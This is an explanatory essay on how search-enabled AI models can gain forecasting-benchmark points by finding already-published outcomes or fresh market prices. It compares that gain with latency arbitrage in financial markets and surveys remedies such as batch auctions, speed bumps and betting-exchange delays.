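# Keeping live forecasting tests of search-enabled AI models from rewarding early or faster data

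## Live forecasting tests of AI models and the ways timing can distort them

A live forecasting test collects probabilities for events that are still open and grades them once the outcomes are known. Researchers use these tests to measure how well AI language models predict elections, economic figures, conflicts and sports results, and how the models compare with people. One of the main tests is ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues described in *ForecastBench* (2025). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a long record of accurate prediction. The institute acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the ranking relies on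 extrapolation, and many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially.

With margins that thin, it matters whether a model earned its points by judging the evidence well or by seeing it before anyone else in the comparison. Timing leakage is a gain in score that comes from when a forecaster saw information rather than from how well it reasoned.

### Questions, prices and models that search

A forecasting question describes a possible event precisely enough that someone can later check whether it happened, such as "Will core inflation for May exceed 0.3 percent?" Its resolution rules specify the source that will settle it, the date, and how to handle unusual cases. The question resolves when the platform or test organiser officially records the answer, and until then a forecaster can only give a probability.

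Many questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. People usually take a price of 65 cents to mean that traders put the chance at about 65 percent. The economist Charles Manski objected in 2004 that little theory supported this reading. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* provides some theory by giving conditions under which the price equals the traders' average belief and showing that the two are usually close under a broad class of models. That is good enough for most tests, and market prices often serve as the forecast a model has to beat. ForecastBench also builds questions from data series, such as whether a chess player's rating will rise by a certain date.

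A search-enabled model can look up information while it works on a question, in addition to using what it learned in training. For example, Cassi AI's system, which led the main ForecastBench ranking in July 2026, writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent pages and filters them for relevance and recency. Several models then forecast from that material, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

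Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the task as estimating P(Z = 1 | I_t) with t < τ, where Z is 1 if the event happens, I_t is the information available before the forecast is made at time t, and τ is the resolution date. They also require that the target be unobserved when the forecaster answers. A live test can easily break this second condition, because the answer may come out before the platform records it. I_t can then contain the answer even though t is still earlier than τ.

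### The Brier score

The usual grade for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. For N questions, with f the stated probability and o the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25. (The public ForecastBench ranking now converts this into an index adjusted for difficulty, on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100 percent is perfect and higher is better.)

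The score rewards honesty, and a line of algebra shows why. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports f. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other term, (f − p)², is zero only when f equals p, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score. Someone who believes the probability is 0.65 but reports 0.90 worsens their expected score by 0.0625. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when the true belief is the only best report. Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 0.5, is not strictly proper, since forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 score the same. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, advise against ever using it as the main measure.

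*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four recent models on forecasting questions from Polymarket and another exchange. Without search results, the models scored between 0.258 and 0.300 (lower is better), worse than forecasting 0.5 on every question. With search results, they scored between 0.217 and 0.244, while the market price scored 0.176.

The term p(1 − p) is the penalty for honestly reporting uncertainty. It falls to zero for a forecaster who has already read the answer, regardless of when or how they read it.

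### Live and retrospective evaluation

According to Paleka and colleagues, the gold standard is to ask a model about unresolved events and score its answers once the events resolve. Because this can take months or years, many researchers instead use retrospective evaluation, in which they ask questions that have already resolved and restrict the model to information from an earlier date.

The restriction is hard to enforce because the answer can reach a model in two ways, which *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes. A model that searches can find reports written after the event and look up the answer instead of forecasting it. Date filters do not reliably prevent this, as *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) documents for Google and DuckDuckGo. The outcome may also be in a newer model's training data. Sometimes the fact that a question has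 resolved is enough to reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model tested in 2025 can deduce "no" from the date and the fact that the question has resolved, without any information about her health.

In a live evaluation, a model cannot have memorised the outcomes in training because they did not yet exist, so Epoch AI is right to describe ForecastBench as free of any risk of training contamination. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) makes the stronger claim that live benchmarks "cannot leak outcomes", and Karger and colleagues similarly describe their questions as having no known answer at the time of submission. These stronger claims are true for a model without search, but for a model with search they hold only if nobody publishes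 the answer before the forecast deadline, which depends on each question's schedule.

### The life of one question

The table follows an invented question about inflation in May through two tests. The tests differ in when the organiser builds the question set and when it stops accepting forecasts.

| Moment | What happens | Test with an early deadline | Test with a late deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
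| Writing | Someone drafts the question and its rules | 1 May | 1 May |
| Freezing | The organiser copies the question into the test set, often with its current price (the freeze value) | 10 May | 2 June |
| Forecast deadline | The organiser stops accepting forecasts | 20 May | 12 June, evening |
| Determination time | The month ends, and its prices can no longer change | 31 May | 31 May |
| Publication time | The statistics office releases the figure | 12 June, 8:30 am | 12 June, 8:30 am |
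| Resolution time | The platform records the answer | 14 June | 14 June |

The early deadline requires every forecaster to predict. The late deadline lets a model that searches on the afternoon of 12 June read the figure in the news, even though the question still counts as unresolved and the test is still live by the usual definition. A deadline of 5 June would fall between the two. May's prices would already be set, but the official figure would not be out, so a forecaster would still have to infer it from the partial data available.

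Platforms normally resolve questions some time after the answer is published. On Polymarket, someone must first propose an outcome and post a bond, typically $750. The market resolves about two hours later if nobody objects, or in four to six days if someone disputes the outcome. Trading continues until resolution, so a market can stay open for hours or days after everyone who follows the news knows how it will end.

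Some exchanges stop trading before the answer is published. Kalshi's *CORECPI*, a contract on monthly US core inflation, stops trading at 8:25 am on release day, five minutes before the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the number. The contract expires at 10:00 and normally settles by the next day. A test organiser who borrows this question but accepts forecasts until midnight loses this protection, because the test's own deadline falls after the release.

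The answer to a question can also become public before the official announcement. If the question is whether a film's review score will end above some threshold, the running score on a public website may effectively settle it days before the closing date. An organiser who checks only the announcement date will miss such cases.

### Three routes of timing leakage

The simplest way timing can distort a live test is for the answer to be public already when the model searches, which happens even in careful tests. Tao and colleagues recorded the results that four commercial search services returned every two days for 150 open questions, and stopped recording each question before its event began. A language model that knew the outcomes then checked the results for 60 settled questions and flagged 10 percent of the questions because their search results nearly stated the outcome. Most of the flagged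 cases were either outcomes already public at the time, including a review score above its threshold, or false alarms, such as an article about an earlier game. The true share in this one modest batch is therefore somewhat below 10 percent. There is no reason to expect so low a share in tests that don't stop recording before the event.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) excludes three systems from its ForecastBench results because their forecasts were late and search could have turned up the actual outcomes. The same problem can affect a forecast submitted on time if the outcome was available before the forecast was made.

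A disputed case shows that it also matters what the test is supposed to measure. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a model read a news summary written after a market's deadline had passed, while the market was still trading at 0.006. Some readers called this leakage. A note added in October 2026 replies that the model and the market had information up to the same moment. As a comparison with the market, that seems fair. As a test of foresight it is not much use, since there was hardly anything left to foresee. (The summary happened to misstate what had happened, and the model got the question wrong.)

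Newer data can distort a score even when the question is still unresolved. The model may have read yesterday's poll or a provisional count, while its human rivals answered last week or the reference price dates from the day the organiser froze the question set. On ForecastBench, that day is ten days before forecasts are due. *TimeSeek* (2026) points out that markets gather information continuously, and that a late price often contains much more of it than an early one. Search results also change quickly. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches two days after the first round, 71 percent of the page addresses were new.

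It is less clear how much a few extra days help. In the same study, the models' scores stayed roughly flat as the events came closer, despite the new pages, so more recent material evidently does not help much by itself. I would judge the risk differently for a question where a single release, such as a weekly case count, largely determines the outcome.

The third way timing can distort a test is through current market prices, which give a model an advantage if it can read them and others cannot. Paleka and colleagues note that ForecastBench scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's own forecast, so a system could match the standard simply by retrieving the latest crowd figure. The first ForecastBench results suggest how much a price helps. On market questions, where the freeze value is the market price, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score improved from 0.133 to 0.107 when the freeze values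 were added to the same instructions. On questions built from data series, where the freeze value is only a baseline number, it scored 0.138 both with and without them. Karger and colleagues supplied the prices openly, so no model gained an unfair lead, but a model that finds a price by searching gets a similar, unplanned benefit.

A model can see the market price by accident. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* reports that 8 of its 1,024 news summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it, and treats those eight as genuine leakage. Tao and colleagues hide any search result that shows the question's own price. If trading continues after the news is out, a price of 0.99 also reveals the publicly known answer.

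### What a lookup is worth

In the table's late-deadline example, the inflation figure appears at 8:30 in the morning, the test accepts forecasts until that evening, and the platform resolves the question two days later. The figure is above the threshold, so the outcome is 1.

One model, the reasoner, works from evidence gathered before the release and says 0.65. Its score on the question is (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. The other, the searcher, finds the figure that afternoon and says 0.99, which scores (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001. Now suppose that 5 questions in a test of 100 go this way and that the two models do equally well on the other 95. The searcher's average comes out better by

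5 × (0.1225 − 0.0001) / 100 = 0.00612

or about 0.006, without any better forecasting. The gain resembles latency arbitrage, the profit a fast trader makes by acting on public news before slower traders change their outdated quotes.

An advantage of 0.006 is enough to change a model's rank. Three of the four models that Tao and colleagues compared were within 0.003 of one another. In the first ForecastBench ranking of models on the full question set, the top three scored 0.123, 0.126 and 0.128, so an improvement of 0.006 would have moved the third to first place.

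The example also favours the reasoner, because all five events happened and it had leaned towards yes each time. If its 0.65 is well calibrated, 35 percent of such events will not happen, and it will take a penalty of 0.4225 on each of those. Its expected score per question is then 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, and looking up five answers in a hundred would give a searcher a lead of about 0.011. Adding more questions reduces the noise in both averages but does not shrink that lead if the same share of them have public answers.

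## Latency arbitrage: how speed earns money from public news

The searcher's gain in the inflation example resembles latency arbitrage, which economists have studied closely in share and futures markets. Their main finding is that traders can profit from being faster even when everyone sees the news at the same instant.

### The limit order book

Most stock exchanges run a continuous limit order book, an electronic list of standing offers to buy and sell. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If an order to buy at $100.10 arrives while someone is offering to sell at that price or lower, the exchange completes the trade immediately. Otherwise the order stays on the list until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. The highest standing offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread.

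A market maker is a firm that keeps open offers to both buy and sell a share. If it bids $99.90 and asks $100.10, investors buy at ten cents above the midpoint and sell at ten cents below it. The market maker earns those ten cents, half the spread, on each trade. In return, it takes the risk that the share's value will change while its offers are still open.

The exchange's computer processes the messages for each share one at a time, in order of arrival. This rule dates from the trading floor, but a computer can separate two orders by a millionth of a second, which nobody on the floor could do. It also has to put even simultaneous messages in some order.

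### Why the market maker usually loses the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace the speed race to this one-at-a-time processing. In their model, everyone can read a share's value from a public signal, such as the price of a closely related asset. N equally fast firms watch the signal, and one of them acts as market maker. Investors who trade for their own reasons arrive at random and pay the market maker half the spread.

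Then the signal jumps by more than half the spread, and every firm sees the jump at the same time and agrees on the new value. The market maker sends a message to cancel its outdated quote, while the other N − 1 firms send orders to trade against it. Each message is equally likely to be processed first, so the market maker cancels in time with probability 1/N and trades at a loss with probability (N − 1)/N. Traders call this sniping, and the firm that succeeds has no information that the others lack.

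Suppose one of five fast firms is the market maker, and it quotes a bid of $99.90 and an ask of $100.10 for 1,000 shares. News raises the value from $100.00 to $100.30. Whoever buys at the old ask gains 20 cents a share, or $200. The market maker has a four in five chance of losing that amount, so its expected loss is $160, and each of the four snipers has an expected gain of $40.

Suppose a typical day has ten jumps of this size, up or down, and twenty investor trades of 1,000 shares. The market maker earns 20 × $100 = $2,000 from investors and loses 10 × $160 = $1,600 to snipers, leaving $400. Each sniper also makes 10 × $40 = $400. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of firms.

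| Fast firms | Market maker's income from investors | Its expected loss to snipers | Profit of each firm | Profit of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 5 | $2,000 | $1,600 | $400 | $2,000 |
| 10 | $2,000 | $1,800 | $200 | $2,000 |

Competition pushes the spread down only until quoting and sniping are equally profitable. If one of the five firms quoted nine cents either side of the midpoint, it would earn $1,800 from investors and lose an expected $1,680 to snipers. It would keep $120, when it could make $400 by sniping someone else. If the market maker quoted eleven cents, a rival would undercut it.

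In symbols, let λ_i be the number of investor trades a day, λ_p the number of public jumps, h half the spread, and L the loss when a sniper hits an outdated quote. Quoting and sniping pay the same when

λ_i h − λ_p L (N − 1)/N = λ_p L / N

which simplifies to

λ_i h = λ_p L

The spread does not depend on N, the number of competing firms, and investors pay the full cost of sniping through it. In the example, a slow market maker, which never cancels in time, would earn $2,000 and lose $2,000, so it would break even at the same spread. Slow firms can therefore keep quoting even though they lose every race.

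The profits in the table are before the cost of speed, which includes microwave links, specialised hardware and computers placed next to the exchange's own. If that comes to $400 a day for each firm, five firms can cover it. If it falls to $200, ten can, and their total spending is still $2,000. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the decision to invest as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has reason to buy a faster link, both to trade against its rivals' outdated quotes and to stop them from doing the same to it. Once every firm has bought the link, they have all spent money and none has an advantage.

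### Futures in Chicago and a fund in New York

Budish and his co-authors tested the idea on two assets that track the S&P 500 share index, a futures contract traded in Chicago and an exchange-traded fund traded in New York. Their prices move almost in step over a minute but hardly move together over a millisecond, because a price change in one city takes time to reach the other. In one case the researchers describe, the futures contract jumped by about 2.5 index points, and for a moment anyone fast enough could buy the fund at its old price and sell the futures contract at its new one.

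Budish and colleagues' data run from 2005 to 2011, when trading became much faster. The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit per opportunity barely changed, at roughly 0.08 index points for each unit traded, and the number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility. They conclude that competition raised the speed a firm needs to win but did not reduce the profit available, as their model predicts. They estimate that this one arbitrage is worth about $75 million a year.

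Kuhle (2022), in *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage*, accepts that the gaps exist but explains them differently. A large investor splits a purchase between the two cities to get a better price, and one order arrives before the other. A fast trader sees the first order, buys in the other city, and resells when the second order arrives. In Kuhle's explanation, the investor's own order causes the jump in Chicago, and the investor could avoid the loss by giving both orders the same execution time. Kuhle calculates that if an investor in Albany sends both orders at once, 96 percent of trades are exposed. If both orders are instead set to execute 150 milliseconds after sending, more than 99 percent of trades execute simultaneously.

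Prices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right for a given gap. But Kuhle's figures are based on ordinary internet delays, and an investor big enough to move the whole index is unlikely to trade over a connection that slow. Timed orders would also not help a market maker whose quote goes out of date because a government has just published a statistic.

### Measuring races in London

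The futures data, like other ordinary market data, also leave out orders that arrived too late. They record only trades and changes to the order book, so a researcher can see who won but not whether anyone else was racing. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which include failed attempts. The records cover the 350 largest UK-listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages, with timestamps accurate to a microsecond (a millionth of a second).

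They counted a cluster of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- The messages were either a mix of attempts to trade and attempts to cancel, or all attempts to trade.
- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

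For the last condition, the window was the time the exchange took to respond to the first message plus 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction observed from any trader. The window averaged about 200 microseconds and was capped at 500.

A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The gap between the first success and the first failure was most often 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, small random delays inside the exchange let the later message win. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day per share but accounted for about 22 percent of the money traded in FTSE 100 shares. Six firms won 82 percent of the races.

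The average race was worth only about £2, but race profits added up to 0.42 basis points of all trading (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), or about £42,000 for every £1 billion traded. They equaled 0.53 basis points of trading outside races, where investors paid about 3.2 basis points in half-spreads. Aquilina and colleagues therefore estimate that trading would be about 17 percent cheaper without sniping. They extrapolate that race profits total roughly £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion in share markets worldwide.

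### Disputes over the London estimates

Trading firms objected soon after the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's market regulator, published the first version of the study in January 2020. FIA EPTA (2020), in *FCA Occasional Paper "Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'"*, made seven criticisms on behalf of 28 firms that trade with their own money. It recalculated the UK total as about £13.5 million, or £3.1 million on stricter assumptions.

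Most of that reduction comes from excluding races in which the owner of the quote never tried to cancel it, about 70 percent of the races. FIA EPTA takes the lack of a cancellation attempt as a sign that the owner was happy to trade.

*Addendum to Occasional Paper 50* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2020), published that June in response to comments from academics and the industry, reports that traders trying to hit a quote won about 90 percent of races, while those trying to cancel one won only 10 percent. Firms outside the top six owned 58 percent of the quotes that traded in races, by value, but tried to cancel in fewer than 8 percent of the races that involved their quotes, compared with 35 percent for the top six. The slower firms lost an average of 1.9 basis points on these trades within ten seconds, even after counting the spread they earned, but made a small profit on trades outside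 races. This suggests that they were not content with the trades they made in races.

The more likely reason, and the economists' best guess, is that a slower firm learns that its quote has traded before it works out that the quote was outdated. The timing of the cancellations supports this explanation. When the economists widened the window to 3 milliseconds and still required an attempt to cancel, they found about 85 percent as many races as in their main analysis. Accepting the objection would therefore exclude many real races in which the market maker was too slow.

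The length of the window is harder to settle. FIA EPTA argues that fast firms react in 29 to 50 microseconds, so a window of 200 microseconds or more will include traders responding to something newer. A short window misses races between firms with slower equipment. The economists' own alternatives show that the choice matters a good deal.

| Definition of a race | Share of trading volume | Race profits, in basis points of all trading | Estimated fall in trading costs without sniping |
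|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more participants within 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Three or more participants within the main window | 12% | 0.29 | 10% |
| Two or more participants within the main window | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| Two or more participants within 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| Two or more participants within 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

Even under the narrowest definition, races account for a tenth of all trading, so the phenomenon is real, but any citation of the 17 percent figure should include the range.

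FIA EPTA also complains that the study values each race at the midpoint, a price at which nobody can trade. The economists reply that snipers need not pay the spread to exit a position, because they often post quotes too and are as likely to buy as to sell. That is reasonable for firms that both snipe and post quotes, but four of the top six mostly took other people's quotes.

Another complaint is that some apparent races are accidents. FIA EPTA gives the example of one large order reaching several exchanges at about the same time as other traders' reactions to it. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that if messages arrived independently, a FTSE 100 share would see between three and four coincidences within 500 microseconds each day, compared with 537 recorded races. Pure chance therefore can't explain the total, but some races could still be accidents of the kind FIA EPTA describes, because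 messages with a common cause do not arrive independently.

Two criticisms seem valid to me. The data are from 2015, when the parties to a trade learned of it before the public did, and the London exchange has since removed that advantage. The worldwide figure is also weak, since London handles only about 2.6 percent of global electronic share trading and other exchanges work differently. Neither criticism affects the most important finding here, that public news regularly produced winners and losers a few microseconds apart.

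### Fast reading and research

A market maker can also lose to someone who really does know more. If λ_r is the number of times a day that a trader learns something the market maker cannot yet see, the equation for the spread becomes

λ_i h = (λ_p + λ_r) L

The market maker loses L in both cases and has to charge for both. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, which are meant to remove the λ_p term and leave λ_r in place. In the London data, races account for about 31 percent of the price movement that follows trades. The other 69 percent follows trades outside races. Some of that presumably reflects research, but the data cannot separate it from slower reactions to news.

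Without the winner of a race, the price would have changed a few microseconds later, since the failed messages show that other firms were about to make the same trade. By contrast, an analyst who spends a month estimating a retailer's sales from visits to its shops may be the only one who knows that the price is wrong, and without that work it could stay wrong until the company reports.

FIA EPTA argues that markets should reward participants who make prices more informative. That is a good reason to reward the analyst, but a weak reason to reward a sniper whose rivals would have moved the price almost immediately. FIA's *The myths around latency arbitrage*, an industry opinion post defending fast access to market data, makes the same distinction between speed and forecasting skill. It compares trading firms with bookmakers at the racecourse, and argues that being there keeps their odds up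 to date but makes them no better than people at home at predicting which horse will win.

A forecasting test should measure the second ability. In the May inflation example, a model that reads the official figure at 8:31 on release day resembles the sniper, because any rival that searched then would find the same number. A model that estimates inflation on 5 June from fuel prices, rents and air fares is doing research, even if all of its sources are public. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the advantage would remain if every rival had the same documents and plenty of time to read them. A better way of combining the partial data would still produce a better forecast, but the lead from seeing the official figure first would disappear.

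Some cases fall between the two. Aquilina and colleagues describe cases where one firm understands a signal so much sooner than the others that they see they are too late and never send an order. Their method misses these cases because no order fails. For models that search, the equivalent might be a long court ruling that settles a question in a paragraph deep inside it. The ruling is public, but finding and understanding that paragraph takes some ability. Whether a test should reward that ability depends on what the organiser wants to measure.

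Traders in London won by microseconds, but a slow model that searches can still win if it runs after the answer appears and its rivals ran before.

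## Batch auctions and delays: how markets reduce the advantage of speed

A lead of a few microseconds is worth money only because exchanges process orders one at a time. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges instead collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and execute them together in a frequent batch auction. Several exchanges have chosen a milder remedy and delay some orders briefly. Stock markets, a betting exchange and Polymarket have each tried one of these approaches, so there is evidence on how well they work.

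### One auction, step by step

A batch auction runs as follows.

1. The exchange opens an interval. Traders send orders that state a quantity and the worst price they will accept, and they can change or withdraw them until the interval closes.
2. The exchange keeps the new orders sealed, so nobody can react to anyone else's.
3. At the close, it adds up how many shares traders want to buy and to sell at each price, and finds the price at which the two sides meet.
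4. Everyone who trades does so at that one price, including buyers who had offered more and sellers who had asked for less.
5. The exchange publishes the price, the quantity traded and the unfilled orders, and the next interval begins.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives a small example based on the Taiwan Stock Exchange. Buyers want 20 shares at 10.00 Taiwan dollars and another 50 at 9.99. Sellers offer 50 shares at 10.00 and another 50 at 10.01. In the auction, 20 shares trade at 10.00. The remaining 30 shares for sale at 10.00 and the bids for 50 at 9.99 stay on the list for the next auction.

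### How often a lead still matters

Suppose each interval lasts L, and after any piece of news a fast trader's order reaches the exchange d sooner than a slow trader's, where d is no longer than L. The two orders land in different batches only if the interval closes between them, which happens when the fast order arrives during the last d of the interval. If news is equally likely at any moment, the probability of this is d/L, so the probability that both orders land in the same batch is (L − d)/L.

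Mavroudis (2019), in *Libra*, works through a case with a lead of 1 millisecond, a cautious upper limit for traders whose computers stand in the exchange's own data centre. Such a lead can come from a less crowded connection as well as from a quicker reaction. He assumes that two traders in the same batch are equally likely to get the shares, so the slower one wins with probability

½ × (L − d)/L

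The first two rows below are his, and the others extend the calculation.

| Interval L | News events for which the 1 ms lead decides the race (d/L) | Races the slower trader wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 50% | 25% |
| 3 ms | 33% | 33% |
| 10 ms | 10% | 45% |
| 100 ms | 1% | 49.5% |

Mavroudis sees this as a weakness of batch auctions, because the interval has to be many times longer than the lead to make the race nearly even. Leads in practice are short enough that this is easy to arrange. In London, the median gap between the first success and the first failure was 46 microseconds. With an interval of a tenth of a second, that lead would matter for about one news event in 2,000.

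A random delay for each order helps the slower trader less. Suppose each order is delayed by a random time between 0 and 2 milliseconds, and one trader again has a lead of 1 millisecond. The slower order gets ahead only if the faster order's delay is more than 1 millisecond longer, which happens one time in eight. Traders can also send several copies of the same order, hoping that one gets a short delay.

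In Libra, the design Mavroudis proposes, the first order to arrive starts a timer, and when the timer runs out, the exchange puts the competing traders in random order. Traders who respond to the same news within the timer's length therefore have the same chance of going first, and because there are no fixed closing times, no boundary can fall between them. Cancellations go through immediately. Mavroudis reports that a trial on a currency exchange with more than 5,000 users reduced sniping and otherwise had little effect on the market.

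### Competition on price

The coin toss in that calculation decides who gets the shares, but a batch auction also changes how much the winner gains from them. In the earlier example, news raised a share's value to $100.30 while a market maker was still offering 1,000 shares at $100.10. In a continuous market, the first of four snipers to arrive buys them and gains $200.

In a batch auction, all four can bid. A sniper who bids $100.10 will lose to one who bids $100.15, so each has a reason to outbid the others until the price reaches $100.30. At that price, there are bids for 4,000 shares and an offer of 1,000, so the market maker sells. It loses nothing, even if it missed the news, and whichever sniper gets the shares pays their full value. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the proposal, describes the effect as a move from competition on speed to competition on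 price.

This protection works only if the batch includes at least two informed bidders. If only one sniper gets its order in before the batch closes, and the market maker has not cancelled, that sniper can still buy below the new value. This is one reason very short intervals may achieve little.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

Until 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large stock market that relied mainly on batch auctions, which it ran every five seconds. On 23 March 2020 it switched to continuous trading, so economists could study the reverse of the change that Budish and his co-authors propose. If they are right, market makers should have started losing more to snipers after the switch.

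Indriawan and colleagues studied the 100 largest Taiwanese companies. They paired each with a Korean company of similar size, trading volume and volatility, and compared November 2019 through January 2020 with May through July 2020. Their estimate of the effect is the change in Taiwan minus the change in Korea. Korea is a useful comparison because its stock market is close to Taiwan's in size and the two countries went through the early pandemic in a similar way.

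| Measure | Estimated effect of the switch to continuous trading |
|---|---|
| Market makers' loss when the price moves against them within 15 seconds of a trade | +36.4% |
| What market makers keep after that loss (before other costs) | −10.9% |
| Spread that traders actually paid | +5.1% |
| Spread on display | +13.3% |
| Shares on offer at the best prices | −3.4% (weak evidence) |

The first result matches the theory's prediction, and it is large. Traders paid only part of this cost, because market makers kept less on each trade. Perhaps continuous trading lets market makers sell unwanted shares sooner, or more firms compete to quote, but the data cannot separate these explanations. In the less frequently traded shares, the two effects cancelled out, so trading cost the same as before. Costs rose in the busiest shares, where one would expect the most races.

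Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same event. The firm, a large market maker with a commercial interest in how exchanges run, reports that the quantity on offer more than doubled and that spreads fell. The estimates that use Korean shares as a comparison deserve more weight, because the switch came in the same month that the pandemic hit share prices worldwide. Those estimates also held when the economists included the months closest to the crash. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of continuous trading from the effects of other changes made on the same day. The Taiwan Monthly's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024) notes that the exchange also introduced new types of order that day, including orders to buy at whatever price is available.

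Taiwan's earlier history offers some evidence against long intervals. Between 2010 and 2014, the exchange cut the time between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 in four steps. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that market quality improved overall. The two studies are consistent if the best interval is short but not zero. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Fricke and Gerig that a typical large US share would trade best with an interval of a few seconds.

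European exchanges also offer periodic auctions, but alongside continuous trading. Indriawan and his co-authors warn that this makes the auctions' effects harder to measure. If traders who fear snipers move to the auctions, trading costs in the auctions will look low and costs elsewhere may rise, even if the auctions have made nobody better off. In 2021, the US exchange operator Cboe won approval for periodic auctions that also run alongside continuous trading.

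The Taiwanese data also suggest why so few exchanges have adopted batching. Trading volume rose after Taiwan switched from batch auctions to continuous trading, and exchanges earn money on volume. Snipers hitting outdated quotes probably made some of the extra trades. Adadurov and colleagues add a second commercial reason, that exchanges sell fast connections. The rarity of batch auctions is therefore only weak evidence that they are bad for investors.

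### Speed bumps on exchanges

A speed bump is a deliberate delay before an exchange processes an order. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) distinguishes between symmetric delays, which apply to everyone, and asymmetric delays, which may apply only to orders that would trade against an existing quote.

Delaying all messages equally doesn't change the order in which they arrive. If a sniper is 40 microseconds ahead of the market maker and both messages wait 350 microseconds, the sniper still wins by 40 microseconds. With an asymmetric delay, the sniper's order waits while the market maker's cancellation goes straight through, so the market maker can cancel in time if it reacts within 350 microseconds of the sniper. Mavroudis points out that an asymmetric delay doesn't affect other races, such as those between two snipers after the same quote or two market makers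 competing to post first.

Eurex, a European derivatives exchange, introduced an asymmetric delay in 2019. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) compares trading in French share options before and after the change, using a comparison group and allowing for spillovers between the two groups. Liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, improved on Eurex, and Le Moign concludes that the delay reduced market makers' losses to faster traders.

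Rain in the United States provides a similar natural experiment because it disrupts the microwave links that carry prices between Chicago and New York. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) cites research by Shkilko and Sokolov showing that liquidity improves during these disruptions, with spreads falling by about 2.6 percent. Since exchanges don't control when it rains, the result is unlikely to reflect an exchange choosing a convenient time for a reform.

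### Live bets on Betfair

Betfair, an exchange where people bet against one another on sporting events, is the closest case to forecasting. The odds a bettor offers stay open until someone accepts them or the bettor withdraws them. A goal can make those odds badly wrong, and a spectator in the stadium can accept them before the bettor, watching a delayed broadcast, knows to withdraw them.

Betfair waits before it processes a bet on a match in progress. Brown and Yang (2015), in *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality*, studied changes in the length of this delay. When Betfair lengthened it, the gap between the odds for and against narrowed, and people offered larger amounts, placed orders more often and bet more in total.

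The increase in betting is surprising because a longer wait is a nuisance. Betting probably rose because people are more willing to leave offers open when they have time to withdraw them. Volume also rose in Taiwan, even though the exchange there had removed the protection, so higher volume alone does not show that a market has become fairer.

Betfair resembles a forecasting test because each bet pays out on a definite event, and the news that makes the odds wrong is often part of the outcome itself. People can also keep betting for a while after others have seen what happened, just as forecasters can keep submitting forecasts on a platform that resolves its questions late. A delay of a few seconds helps on Betfair because some spectators see events only slightly later than others. It would not help a bettor who has been away from the screen since half-time.

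Besides delays, another possible response is to equalise access to match data. *Already Scored*, in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, argues that regulators should do this because live betting has become a contest over who receives the data first. Equal access would remove the advantage of being in the stadium, but it would require control over everyone who can see the pitch.

### Polymarket's measures against bots

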